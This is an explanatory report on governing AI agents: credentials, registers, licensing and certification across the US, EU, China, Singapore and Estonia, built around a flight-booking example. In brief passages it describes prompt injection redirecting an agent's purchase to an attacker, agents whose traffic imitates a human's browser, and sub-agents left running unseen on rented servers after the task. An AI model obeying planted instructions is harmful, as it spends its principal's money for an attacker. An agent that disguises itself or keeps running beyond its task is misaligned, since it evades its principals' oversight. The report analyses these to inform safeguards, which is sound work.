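# Governing AI agents: who may create them, how they are certified, and how their credentials could work across platforms

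## What an AI agent is and what others need to know about it

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as calling tools, sending messages or buying things. Most of the agents in wide use reached the market in 2024 and 2025, and people and companies now use them to book travel, fill in forms and pay for goods. The owner of a website that an agent visits usually did not build the agent and has no contract with its developer. The owner must still decide whether to serve the agent or turn it away, and the registers, tests and credentials now under discussion are largely meant to inform that decision.

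*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents from two older kinds of program, chatbots and ordinary scripts. An agent deals directly with the outside world, such as a flight booking site, while a chatbot deals only with its user, who decides whether to act on its answers. A script may also act on the outside world, but it follows steps that a programmer fixed beforehand, whereas an agent can start from an instruction that leaves most of the steps open.

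That openness causes much of the trouble. Clicking "Buy" leaves a record of agreement to one thing, but forwarding an email thread with the words "sort this out" gives much vaguer permission, and the agent's software must work out how far it goes. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation (which maintains widely used login standards), South (2025) names this ambiguity as a main reason agents need new ways to prove who they are and what they may do.

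The line between chatbots and agents is blurry. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. To be included, a product had to work with little supervision, pursue a high-level goal by making at least three tool calls on its own, change things in its environment, and handle loose instructions across a range of tasks. Some products meet these criteria for one request but not the next, in the same chat window, so a website can't tell from a product's name alone whether it is dealing with an agent.

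### A flight for €400

Suppose a traveller gives an agent 24 hours to buy one flight for at most €400. Several parties are involved in the request that reaches the booking site. The model maker trained the underlying AI model. The developer built the agent around that model, adding instructions, memory and tools. The deployer puts the agent to use and sets its permissions. The traveller is the principal, the person on whose behalf the agent acts.

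One company may fill several of these roles, as OpenAI does with its ChatGPT agent. In other products, the roles are split between different parties. HubSpot's Breeze agents run on OpenAI's models and HubSpot's platform, and the business customer configures them. As Staufer and colleagues point out, the platform provider cannot foresee every use and the customer cannot inspect the model, so no one behind the agent can answer for all of it.

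On the receiving side are the relying parties, each of which must decide whether to accept what the agent presents. Before the airline issues a ticket, the agent has to get past:

- the identity provider, the service that logs the traveller in and decides whether software may use the account;
- the booking site, along with any filter it runs against automated traffic;
- the airline, if a different company runs the site;
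- the payment processor and the card network, which carry the charge;
- the traveller's bank, which approves or declines it.

If the agent starts a sub-agent to compare fares, some of these parties will deal with a second piece of software that the traveller may not know about. The purchase can fail if any one of the parties refuses.

### Five questions, and the words for answering them

A relying party may want to know five things about the agent in front of it:

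1. Who is behind it?
2. Which software is it?
3. What may it do?
4. Has anyone tested it?
5. What has it done before?

Shorter lists are common. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) want third parties to be able to verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that it acts for a specific person, and that this person gave it the necessary permissions. Andrew Shikiar heads the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), he asks for verifiable identity, a defined scope of authority, and a trail back to a person who can withdraw that authority. Neither list includes test results or past conduct, which a cautious bank might also ask about.

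The terms used in the answers come from older work on computer security. Many of them lack a single, consistent definition, according to the *Glossary* in the digital identity guidelines from NIST, the US standards agency. The table gives the meanings used here.

| Term | Meaning | In the flight example |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A name or number that refers to one agent or person and proves nothing by itself | An agent number in the request to the booking site |
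| Credential | Signed data that lets its holder prove a fact | A file from the identity provider showing the €400 limit |
| Authentication | Checking that a party is who it says it is | The site checks that the request comes from the agent it names |
| Authorisation | Deciding what an authenticated party may do | The site allows one purchase and no change of password |
| Delegation | A grant of limited authority by a principal to an agent, or by an agent to a sub-agent | "One flight, at most €400, within 24 hours" |
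| Registration | Entry in a list that links agents' identifiers to responsible people or organisations | The deployer's name and contact details, filed under the agent's number |
| Certification | A statement by an assessor that an agent, or the organisation behind it, meets a stated standard | A laboratory's statement that the agent kept to spending limits in tests |
| Accreditation | Recognition that an assessor or issuer is competent to do its work | A national body's approval of that laboratory |

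Credentials depend on digital signatures. The signer holds a pair of mathematically linked keys, which are in effect very large numbers. The signer keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute a signature from a particular message. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature fits the message, and the check fails if somebody has altered even one character. A stranger can therefore verify a signed message without sharing a secret with the signer, provided the stranger knows whose public key it is.

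At the end of 2025, only one of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, signed its web requests so that sites could check them against a key that OpenAI publishes. The documented settings of six others made their traffic resemble that of a person using the Chrome browser.

Authentication establishes less than the everyday word "identity" implies. The US government's *Mapping of NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5 Identification and Authentication Controls* describes it as giving a service confidence that whoever is connecting controls the means of logging in and is the same party that connected before. A separate step, identity proofing, establishes that this party is a particular real person.

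Accreditation matters because certifiers can be bad at their job. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a firm that certified the privacy practices of websites, often without making any checks. They also cite evidence from 2009 that the sites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy.

### Why one answer does not supply another

A correctly signed request from the ChatGPT agent shows a booking site which product sent it, but not which traveller is involved or whether €400 is the limit. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) argues that knowing which software is asking reveals "remarkably little" about whether to let it proceed, and that a service can establish that an agent has authority without learning who granted it. Similarly, a shop can accept a gift card without knowing who bought it.

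Even the question "who is behind it?" combines two questions, whether someone is accountable for the agent and what their name is. Vendors of agent identity systems commonly tie each agent to a verified sponsor and keep a record of what it does. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes a Chinese national design that withholds the user's identity from every business involved and reserves disclosure for an authority acting under due process. An airline still needs the passenger's name, but the passenger may not be the agent's principal, as when a parent sends an agent to buy a ticket for a child.

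"Which software?" is just as hard to answer. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes the trained model, the agent as someone has configured it, the process running on a particular server at a given moment, and the authority that a principal has delegated. An attacker who plants instructions in a web page that the agent reads (a prompt injection) can redirect the configured agent without altering the model or the server. Every signature would still be valid, and the €400 could be spent on the attacker's ticket. Many organisations cannot tell their own agents apart. The paper cites industry figures in which 45.6% ran agents on shared API keys, which are access codes for software.

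Authority also does not imply competence. An agent with valid credentials can stay within every limit the traveller set and still buy a €390 ticket to the wrong airport. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) therefore records identity and delegated authority in a credential, and how reliably the agent works in a separate profile.

Test results apply only to the version tested. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, noted that OpenAI had released new versions of its GPT-4 model without updating the document describing the model's risks and evaluations. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, want model developers to signal such changes so that deployers can renew the agent's credentials. Often, though, an agent has no documented third-party test results to renew; Staufer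 and colleagues found such testing for only three of the 30 agents they studied.

The agent's record looks like the most useful of the five answers, but it is also the easiest to discard. An aircraft's tail number links it to its incidents and repairs, and the owner cannot quickly replace the aircraft with an identical one that has no history. Chan and colleagues acknowledge in *IDs for AI Systems* that a user can paste an agent's old conversation into a new session and get a new identifier with no history. A clean record is therefore worth little unless it is tied to something harder to replace, such as a person or a company. In this case the answers do depend on one another, although even a long record of honest purchases does not give an agent permission to make another.

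Not every relying party should collect all five answers. Flanagan contrasts knowing that someone visited several airline websites with knowing that the same person told an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a set price, and gets them to a job interview their employer doesn't know about. The bank needs to know the amount of the payment and whether the agent has authority to make it, but it doesn't need to know about the interview.

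### Where the ideas came from

Many of these proposals go back to two 2024 papers by Alan Chan, of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, and co-authors. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) proposes three ways for outsiders to see what agents do: identifiers attached to an agent's outputs, real-time monitoring, and logs. It deliberately leaves the design of identifiers open. An identifier might appear on every request or only on important ones such as purchases. It might be visible to the bank, the merchant, or both, and it might identify a specific agent or show only that an agent was involved. The paper also suggests an "agent card" of attached facts, including test results, earlier incidents, and the people responsible.

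*IDs for AI Systems* (June 2024) made the scheme more exact. An ID would contain an identifier and attributes, and would refer to one instance, roughly one user's session with the system, because two sessions with the same model can behave very differently. Before relying on an ID, a party would need to know that nobody altered it in transit, that its stated author issued it, that it belongs to the instance presenting it, and that the author deserves trust. Chan and colleagues showed how existing cryptography could handle the first three and set aside the fourth as a complex social question. Registers, accreditation and trust frameworks (common rules on who may issue credentials and who accepts them) are attempts to establish that trust. Chan and colleagues recommended only limited experiments, mainly where agents move money or contact people, and agents without an ID would still be able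 to use services.

In January 2025, South and colleagues applied existing login standards to AI agents. In their example, an agent buys a flight, and the booking service stores the payment card and enforces the spending limit. If the agent were instead given the card number and asked in writing to stay within budget, the limit would depend on the model's reliability.

Industry protocols spread during 2025. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects models to outside tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents communicate with each other. By the end of the year, 20 of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index supported MCP and six supported A2A. MCP's first design had no authentication, but its developers added it after users objected. Card networks were also preparing their own schemes that year.

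Governments began to address agent identity in 2026. Singapore published a governance framework for agents that treats identity as a core control, and China's internet regulator called for a central platform on which to register them. In the United States, NIST published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which consists mostly of questions, such as what would count as strong authentication for an agent. The first phase of the project is limited to agents inside organisations. It leaves for later outside agents from untrusted sources, which is how an airline would see the traveller's agent. NIST's cybersecurity centre has since released a summary of the comments it received and, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still accepts comments on a rolling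 basis.

People who work on this disagree about how much of it has to be new. In a post drawing on those comments, NIST says many of the difficulties have plagued identity management for decades, and recommends building on existing standards. Otsuka and colleagues argue that extending systems made for humans will fail and that agents need infrastructure designed from first principles. The flight example lends some support to both views. The €400 limit is an ordinary scoped permission, similar to those calendar apps already get through OAuth, the standard behind many "Log in with Google" buttons. But South finds that OAuth works well for agents inside one organisation's systems while the user is present, and may fall short when an agent crosses between organisations or continues without the user. This purchase involves at least a booking site, a card network and a bank, and it may well go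 through while the traveller is asleep.

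## Who may create and deploy an agent

Before the traveller's agent can buy a ticket, a developer has to build it, a deployer has to put it to use, and the booking site, the card network and the bank have to accept it. Each step needs separate permission. A student may build an agent that scores loan applications and run it on invented data without asking anyone, but a European bank that uses the same agent on real applicants takes on legal duties. An airline website can still block an agent that breaks no law, because website owners generally have no duty to serve a stranger's software.

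The United States, the European Union and Singapore don't require a licence just to build an agent. However, the company that supplies the model can refuse a customer, a government can hold back the model itself, an app store can decline to list the product, and a regulator can restrict what the product does in a hospital or a bank. A commercial agent faces these controls in roughly that order, while a home-built one may avoid most of them.

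### The model maker's terms

Many developers have no model of their own. Their software sends text to a model maker's servers, along with an access code that identifies the customer, and receives the model's reply. The model maker sets conditions for using the code and can cancel it, so a private company decides which agents run on its model.

Model providers set conditions on who their customers are and how they use the models. In September 2025, Anthropic stopped serving companies that are majority-owned from countries where it does not offer its models, such as China, wherever those companies operate. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid customers from automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, including credit, insurance and employment, without human review. This rule covers an agent that rejects mortgage applications but not one that books a €400 flight.

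Such terms work best when the model maker deals directly with the deployer. With a product like HubSpot's Breeze, OpenAI supplies the model to HubSpot, and HubSpot's business customer decides what the agent does. If that customer misuses the agent, OpenAI can either cut off HubSpot, which is a drastic response to one customer's conduct, or rely on HubSpot to police its users.

### When a government holds back the model

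Until the summer of 2026, the US government did not decide which AI models the public could use. The change began on 2 June with a White House executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. In it, President Trump credited American leadership in AI partly to refusing to burden the industry with regulation. According to *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, a summary by the law firm McDermott, the order gave three agencies 60 days to devise classified tests of models' hacking abilities and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The agencies also had to draw up a voluntary scheme under which developers would give the government access to such models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

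Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The controls ended public access to both, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The Brennan Center (2026) instead describes a ban on foreigners using Fable. The accounts may differ because a service that cannot tell foreign users from domestic ones has to block everyone to comply. The models returned on 1 July. Until then, any agent built on them, however well it had behaved, had to switch to another model or stop.

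On 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and told the government who they were. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. The government reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it. In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) lists what outsiders still did not know in October, including which models the framework covers and who has access to it.

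Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system. The Center for American Progress article making the same case is also by Conner, so it is not independent support. The sequence of events does support the main point that a developer with a powerful new model now has good reason to wait for the government's agreement, despite the order's disclaimer. But two cases in one month are weak evidence of a settled system, and Anthropic was already in court against the Defense Department when the export controls were imposed.

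The administration has since added a nonbinding accord with the leading companies. On 3 December, its AI task force and company leaders set deadlines for four of the accord's goals, and the companies are to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, and control standards and board reviews are to follow in January (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026).

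Congress may put some of this into law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who tests the model | Conditions for release |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards, but the government could block a dangerous model |
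| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the company, before internal or external use | The model must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block it |

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This may be the most important clause for agents in any of the three. An airline that loses money to a misbehaving agent could have a claim against the model's developer, even without a contract between them. A traveller whose agent buys a ticket to the wrong airport would probably need another remedy, because the traveller is a user of the product and not a third party. The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect only after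 18 months.

American controls apply to models, so they can determine whether the model Fable is available, but they don't cover whether a program built on it may use someone's payment card. According to the news site Forkast, a July 2026 Congressional Research Service report found no US government guidance specifically on agentic AI.

### Admission to stores and directories

A developer with a working agent still has to reach users, often through a store whose operator reviews each product. The big operators have different requirements. At the end of 2025, Apple required apps to get the user's permission before sharing personal data with another company's AI. Google Play required apps that generate content with AI to let users report offensive results without leaving the app. OpenAI, which lists outside developers' apps for use within ChatGPT, required developers to label whether each tool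 only reads data or can also make changes.

Of these three rules, OpenAI's applies most directly to agents, because ChatGPT can use the label to ask the user before a step that has consequences. Apple's rule concerns privacy and Google's concerns content. A developer who wanted to offer the flight agent on all three platforms would have to pass three reviews that check for different things, and the airline would still have no reason to trust the agent with a booking.

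In China, the law requires app stores to check some AI services before listing them. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes measures in force since 15 July 2026 for services that imitate a human personality and offer ongoing emotional interaction. The provider must assess the service's safety and send a report to the provincial internet regulator before launch. It must do so again on reaching 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. App stores must verify the assessment and filing before they list the app, and must act against violations, for example by removing the app. A violator who refuses to correct the problem faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000).

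A regulator can supervise a few stores more easily than thousands of developers. But the measures exclude work assistants and customer service, so they don't cover an ordinary flight-booking agent, though they might cover one that also acted as the traveller's companion between bookings. A store's check also misses anyone who gets the software elsewhere.

### China's Implementation Opinions

On 8 May 2026, China's internet regulator, planning commission and industry ministry addressed agents more generally in the *Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents*. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* provides a full translation and commentary.

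The Opinions divide decisions into those that only the user may make, those that the agent may make with the user's authorisation, and those that the agent may make autonomously. Users keep the right to know what an agent does autonomously and the final say over it. Comparing fares would presumably count as autonomous, while paying up to €400 would need the traveller's authorisation. But the Opinions do not assign particular actions to these classes, so someone still has to. The final say also gives users less control if the agent buys a non-refundable ticket while they are asleep.

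How closely the authorities supervise an agent depends on the field it works in. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the internet regulator and the sector's authority are to decide which uses to permit, and to apply measures such as filing (giving the authorities information about the product), testing and product recalls. For lower-risk fields such as entertainment and office work, the Opinions rely on self-assessment, information reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation. The flight agent is probably a lower-risk consumer product, although its payments bring it close to finance.

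The official text of the Opinions contains no effective date. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), which the government published in English on its own website, gives none either and calls the document "implementation guidelines". Some coverage nevertheless presents the Opinions as law already in force. The news site AlgeriaTech reports that they took effect on 15 July 2026, with mandatory filing, testing and recall powers for agents in healthcare, transport, media and public safety. The official text does not support that list of sectors either. 15 July is the effective date of the separate measures on AI companions, so somebody has probably confused the two documents.

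The list of sectors seems to come from another passage, on technical standards. In Sinocism's translation, printed beside the Chinese text, the authorities plan to "support the formulation of mandatory standards" in healthcare, transport, media and public security. The passage on filing and recalls mentions no sectors.

Much of the rest reads like a plan for future work. The authorities intend to "explore" registration platforms for agents, study the architecture of an "intelligent internet", and guide industry bodies in setting up voluntary credit ratings. The wording on filing, testing and recall is firmer, but regulators must still follow existing laws and standards in those areas. A developer of a medical agent therefore can't learn from the Opinions alone what to file or when, and the health regulator would have to specify that.

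More practical instructions followed within two months. Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines* records that on 1 July the national committee for information security standards, TC260, issued security guidelines for organisations that deploy or use agents. MLex's *China issues new guidelines on deployment, use of AI agents* (2026) reports that they require a security assessment before an agent goes into use. These are also guidelines, but a regulator or a large customer could make compliance a condition of doing business.

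Geopolitechs sums up China's approach as "deploy first, govern along the way", and expects the cost of entering a market to rise the closer an agent gets to finance, healthcare or public security. The text fits that reading, as it lists 19 typical uses the authorities want to promote, including shopping and tourism, and sets no general requirement for permission to build an agent.

### The EU AI Act

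The EU AI Act has no provisions specifically for agents, as Forkast notes, but its general rules for AI systems apply to them. Its "provider" is roughly what this section calls a developer: a person or organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A "deployer" uses the system under its own authority. Purely personal use does not make someone a deployer, so the traveller has no deployer's duties.

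The Act's heaviest duties apply to systems for uses it lists as high-risk, including screening job applicants, judging creditworthiness and deciding who gets public benefits. The provider of such a system must manage its risks, document how it works, build in logging and human oversight, assess whether it meets the Act's requirements and, in most cases, enter it in an EU database before putting it on the market. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep its logs for at least six months. Public authorities that deploy high-risk systems generally have to register their use as well. Buying a plane ticket is not on the list, so an airline would not find the traveller's agent in the database.

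This scheme suits general-purpose agents poorly because it assumes that a provider can state a system's intended purpose and that the purpose won't change. An office manager might ask an agent sold for sorting email to rank job applicants. Under Article 25 of the Act, a company that changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the provider's duties. A small firm could therefore become a provider by giving an agent a single instruction, and would then have to document a model it has never inspected.

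There is still time to sort this out, because most of the Act's high-risk obligations have moved to December 2027 and August 2028, according to AlgeriaTech. AlgeriaTech was unreliable on the Chinese date, but these dates match the postponement that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. Buza and Vaithyanathan (2026) report in *Global Digital Policy Roundup* that the Act's transparency rules and the EU AI Office's power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2026.

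The transparency rules already apply to agents in some situations. Providers must make sure that people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless it is obvious. If the traveller's agent phones the airline, the provider must make sure the clerk knows that the caller is software. The rule does not require the agent to identify itself to a booking website, because a website is not a person.

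### Singapore's voluntary framework

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework is voluntary and mainly concerns deployment. Under it, an organisation should consider whether a task suits an agent, limit the tools and data the agent can reach, and name the people accountable for the agent. It should also require human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible step or a payment.

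If the deployer follows that last recommendation strictly, the agent in the flight example finds a €380 fare at three in the morning and then waits for the traveller to wake up and approve it, by which time the fare may have gone. The deployer could treat the original instruction as advance approval, but then nobody checks the particular ticket.

The University of Hong Kong's *智能体规范应用与创新发展实施意见- Chinese AI Agents Guidelines* (2026) contrasts Singapore's bottom-up approach with China's top-down one. The two approaches differ in who sets the priorities, but the practical difference is smaller for low-risk agents because both governments largely leave deployers to assess themselves.

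### Agents that anyone can run

There is a reasonable case for licensing creators. A creator knows far more about its agent than a booking site can learn from one visit, and checking the creator once could spare thousands of websites from running their own checks. But licensing works only if creators are required to apply.

Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers a computer needs to run the model. Anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can then use the model without an access code, or retrain it to remove its safeguards. OpenClaw is an open-source agent program that people install on their own machines and connect to a model of their choice. In early 2026, it and its derivatives became the fastest-growing open-source projects in history. By running OpenClaw with an open-weight model, the traveller can be the developer, deployer and principal of an agent that no store has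 reviewed and no supplier can cut off from its model.

Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. A Chinese regulator could order a company to recall a medical agent, but an order to recall a downloaded file would have to reach everybody who kept a copy. Khawam still thinks export controls can work at the right chokepoints. The data centres that run the largest models are a plausible chokepoint, since few households own the necessary hardware. Controls there would be of little use against a smaller model running on a laptop.

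A government could try to license the publication of model weights, but in the United States this would be legally difficult. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but wants any licensing regime to include free-speech protections either way. If weights are speech, requiring permission to publish them looks like a prior restraint, which American courts allow only in narrow circumstances. An American licence would also do little about weights published by Chinese companies such as DeepSeek. The EU AI Act largely exempts free and open-source AI systems unless someone puts them to a use that the Act specifically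 regulates.

Controls on model releases could still be useful. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by an estimated three to twelve months, depending on the capability, and a few months' warning could be valuable for a dangerous capability such as breaking into power stations. The delay doesn't matter for buying plane tickets, because models that anyone can already download are good enough. The objection is therefore much stronger against a general licence for agents than against controls on the most dangerous models.

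### Controlling acceptance instead

A home-built agent can't book a flight unless the booking site sells it a ticket and the bank pays. This suggests placing controls on the transaction rather than on who may build an agent. The bank can require proof that the traveller authorised the payment, and decline if the proof is missing, no matter who built the agent. This check works for both open and closed models, and doesn't require anyone to license programmers or inspect home computers.

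However, agents can do some kinds of harm without being accepted by anyone, such as breaking into a server or sending a million fraudulent emails. Some agents also produce traffic that looks like it comes from a person's browser. A website that admits people without credentials will also admit these agents, unless it asks everyone for proof. Controlling which agents are accepted therefore works best where people already face strict checks, as at a bank, and worst on the open web.

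Requiring certification can also be hard on small developers and individuals. If every booking site demanded a certificate from an approved laboratory, a student using OpenClaw would pay about as much as a company with ten million customers. Legislators can exempt smaller developers. According to AlgeriaTech, Illinois enacted a law in July 2026 that requires third-party safety audits only from frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. But China's rules for AI companions require even the smallest provider to complete an assessment before launch.

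A private gatekeeper does not have to make any exemptions. It can easily admit five famous companies and block everyone else, and a booking site with its own agent would gain from keeping out competitors. Chinese authorities want agent platforms to adopt "fair and reasonable" rules but do not specify what would count as unfair.

Small developers would avoid much of this trouble if the required check depended on what the agent was doing. Any agent could search for fares, but a purchase would require confirmation from the traveller's bank. The burden would fall on the principal, who already has a bank account, instead of the developer. This would not be enough for an agent that diagnoses patients or rejects loan applicants, because the principal's consent does not protect the people a mistake would hurt. Requiring developers to test the agent is easier to justify for those uses, even if it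 keeps some small developers out.

### When an agent creates another agent

Suppose the flight agent starts ten sub-agents, each watching a different airline. Under the EU AI Act, only people, companies, public authorities and other bodies can be providers or deployers. The flight agent is software, so it cannot legally be the sub-agents' creator, and the duties must fall on a person or organization.

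If the sub-agents are fresh copies of the same product, the developer and deployer remain the same, and the main question is whether the traveller's permission covers the copies. China's Opinions require agents to stay within the user's authorisation, and a developer could hardly meet that requirement if a sub-agent were allowed to do things its parent may not. The limit also has to apply to the sub-agents as a group, because otherwise ten sub-agents that may each spend €400 could together spend €4,000 without any of them breaking a rule.

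An agent may also ask another company's agent for help, for instance through Google's Agent2Agent protocol. This does not create a new agent. The other company deployed the agent that helps and should be responsible for it, although the company that deployed the traveller's agent chose to let the two communicate.

Responsibility is hard to assign when an agent writes a new agent, rents a server and leaves the new agent running there, because no human designed it. One could treat the deployer of the original agent as both developer and deployer of the new one, because the deployer set the permissions. That seems fair to a company that deliberately switched on the ability to create agents, but harsh on a traveller who installed OpenClaw and asked for a cheap flight. The developer of the original agent could have shipped it with that ability switched off. A sensible default would be to require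 express permission for starting new agents, as for spending money, and to treat whoever grants it as the creator. If nobody granted it, the developer who left the ability switched on would be responsible.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to regulating AI systems that create other AI systems. It would let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, require "meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues interpret as a power to ban fully automated AI research and development. That power is aimed at frontier models that build their own successors, so it would not cover a fare-watching program on a rented server. The server may keep running after the 24 hours are up and the traveller has a ticket, and the traveller may not know it exists. Permission to create a sub-agent therefore needs an end date and someone who can enforce it.

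## Registers that tie an agent to a responsible person

A sub-agent left running on a rented server after the traveller has a ticket may send fare searches to an airline for weeks. The airline sees an internet address and perhaps the name of a hosting company, but can't tell from either whom to ask to switch the program off. With a register, the airline could look up a number and reach a person or company that has to deal with the complaint.

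Cars, ships, companies and internet domains all have registers like this. Registers for agents are mostly plans, and the plans differ even on whether a registration number belongs to a person, a piece of software or one running copy of it.

### From application to removal

Suppose the traveller wants to enter the flight agent in an official register. The entry would go through seven steps:

1. The traveller applies, giving a name, contact details and whatever else the operator of the register wants to know, such as who developed the agent.
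2. The operator checks that the applicant exists and is the person named on the form.
3. The operator issues an identifier and files it with the applicant's details.
4. The booking site receives the identifier with a request and looks it up. The reply may contain the traveller's name, or only confirm that somebody is responsible.
5. The traveller updates the entry after moving house or switching to another developer's agent.
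6. After a serious complaint, the operator suspends the entry, and anyone who looks it up gets a warning.
7. When the traveller stops using the agent, the operator retires the number. The old record stays on file, because the airline may dispute a charge months later, and nobody else ever gets the same number.

Most of a register's value comes from checking the applicant's identity. Until November 2025, people could become directors on Britain's company register without proving who they were, and criminals set up companies in strangers' names. A register of agents with the same weakness could give the airline the name and address of someone who had never heard of the agent.

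Looking up an agent's number isn't enough to identify it, because every site the agent visits sees the number and could use it in the site's own requests. The agent also has to prove that the number belongs to it, usually with a cryptographic key. Entries also go out of date. Yearly renewal catches people who have moved or died, but it cancels the numbers of people who forgot to renew, too.

An agent can finish its task before anyone suspends it. The flight agent has 24 hours to buy its ticket, and a complaint may take longer than that to reach someone who can act on it. The operator could suspend agents before investigating complaints, but then a business could get a competitor's agent suspended by filing false ones.

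### What gets the number

If one person has ten agents and each starts twenty sub-agents a day, a register of people needs one entry and a register of agents needs ten. A register of running copies needs 200 new entries a day for the sub-agents alone, or 73,000 a year, nearly all of them for software that stopped running within hours.

If 100,000 Estonians used agents this heavily, the register would gain 7.3 billion entries a year. Luukas Ilves, a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, writes in *Built for Delegation* (2026) that X-Road, the country's data exchange, handles several billion queries a year. Computers could therefore probably store the entries, but no official could check them. The deployer's software would have to file them automatically, so the register's accuracy would depend on the deployer.

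If the number identifies the person, the airline knows whom to contact but not which of the ten agents caused the trouble. Suspending the number stops all ten, including the one that pays the electricity bill. If each agent has its own number, the operator can suspend one and leave the other nine running, but someone has to decide when an update has turned an agent into a different one. *How to Count AIs*, a law article, points out that a "single" agent is often already a group of running copies based on several models, and that AIs can copy, split and merge. A court that wants to hold someone accountable first has to find out which AI acted.

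American drone rules have two levels of registration. A hobbyist registers once and puts the same number on every drone, while a commercial operator registers each drone separately. A similar system could work for agents. The traveller would register once, and a bank would register each agent that moves customers' money. Deployers could number sub-agents themselves and keep the list in case anyone asks for it. That would also have helped the airline with its stray fare searches, provided the sub-agent sent its own number along with the registered one.

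### Estonia's agent code

Estonia already gives every resident an eleven-digit personal code. State registers, banks, pharmacies and schools file their records under it. The code is not secret and appears on invoices and class lists. Ilves explains that knowing someone's code does not let you act as that person, because that takes an ID card or a phone-based equivalent, plus the PINs.

Estonians also use these codes to give each other limited powers, which Ilves calls mandates. A mandate records who grants a power, who receives it, what it covers and when it ends. An accountant files a company's taxes under her own code, with rights the company has granted her, so she doesn't need the owner's login. Ilves counted more than 191 separate permissions for tax and customs reporting alone. Software that does the same bookkeeping has no code of its own, so the tax office's systems identify only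 the owner.

The plan to fill this gap became public on 17 June 2026. According to the Government of Estonia's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026), an advisory board called Eesti.ai agreed to go ahead with "AI ID codes", and Prime Minister Kristen Michal backed the proposal. People and companies could give an agent limited powers instead of access to everything they have. An owner might let an agent only view data, prepare a document, draw up a payment or act within a spending limit, such as the traveller's €400.

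Estonia's announcement left open who would be liable and when the scheme would start, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Estonia aims to be first to give AI agents official digital IDs*. Five days later, a government spokesman told the Spanish news agency EFE that much work remained before Estonia could issue its first code, as ABC Color's *Estonia planea crear identificaciones digitales para agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reported.

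In the Estonian design under discussion, a person would request a second code in the same format as their personal code but from a visibly different series. The working assumption in August was that the new codes would begin with 9, a digit that no Estonian's personal code starts with. A separate register would hold the new codes and tie each one to its owner. Bloomberg ran a headline about Estonia granting "AI bots legal rights", and a former Estonian minister wrote of the world's first official non-human member of society. Ilves thought nearly all of this missed the point, though he was giving a personal view and not government policy.

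On this account, the code stands for a second, machine-operated identity of the same person rather than a piece of software. Any number of agents can act through that identity, so the person with ten agents and 200 sub-agents a day would need only one extra code. The owner attaches mandates to the identity, just as a company does for its accountant. Ilves cites an argument by Taavi Kotka, who also once ran the government's IT, that a person might use dozens of agents in dozens of versions in a single day and needs one separate identity to entrust to all of them.

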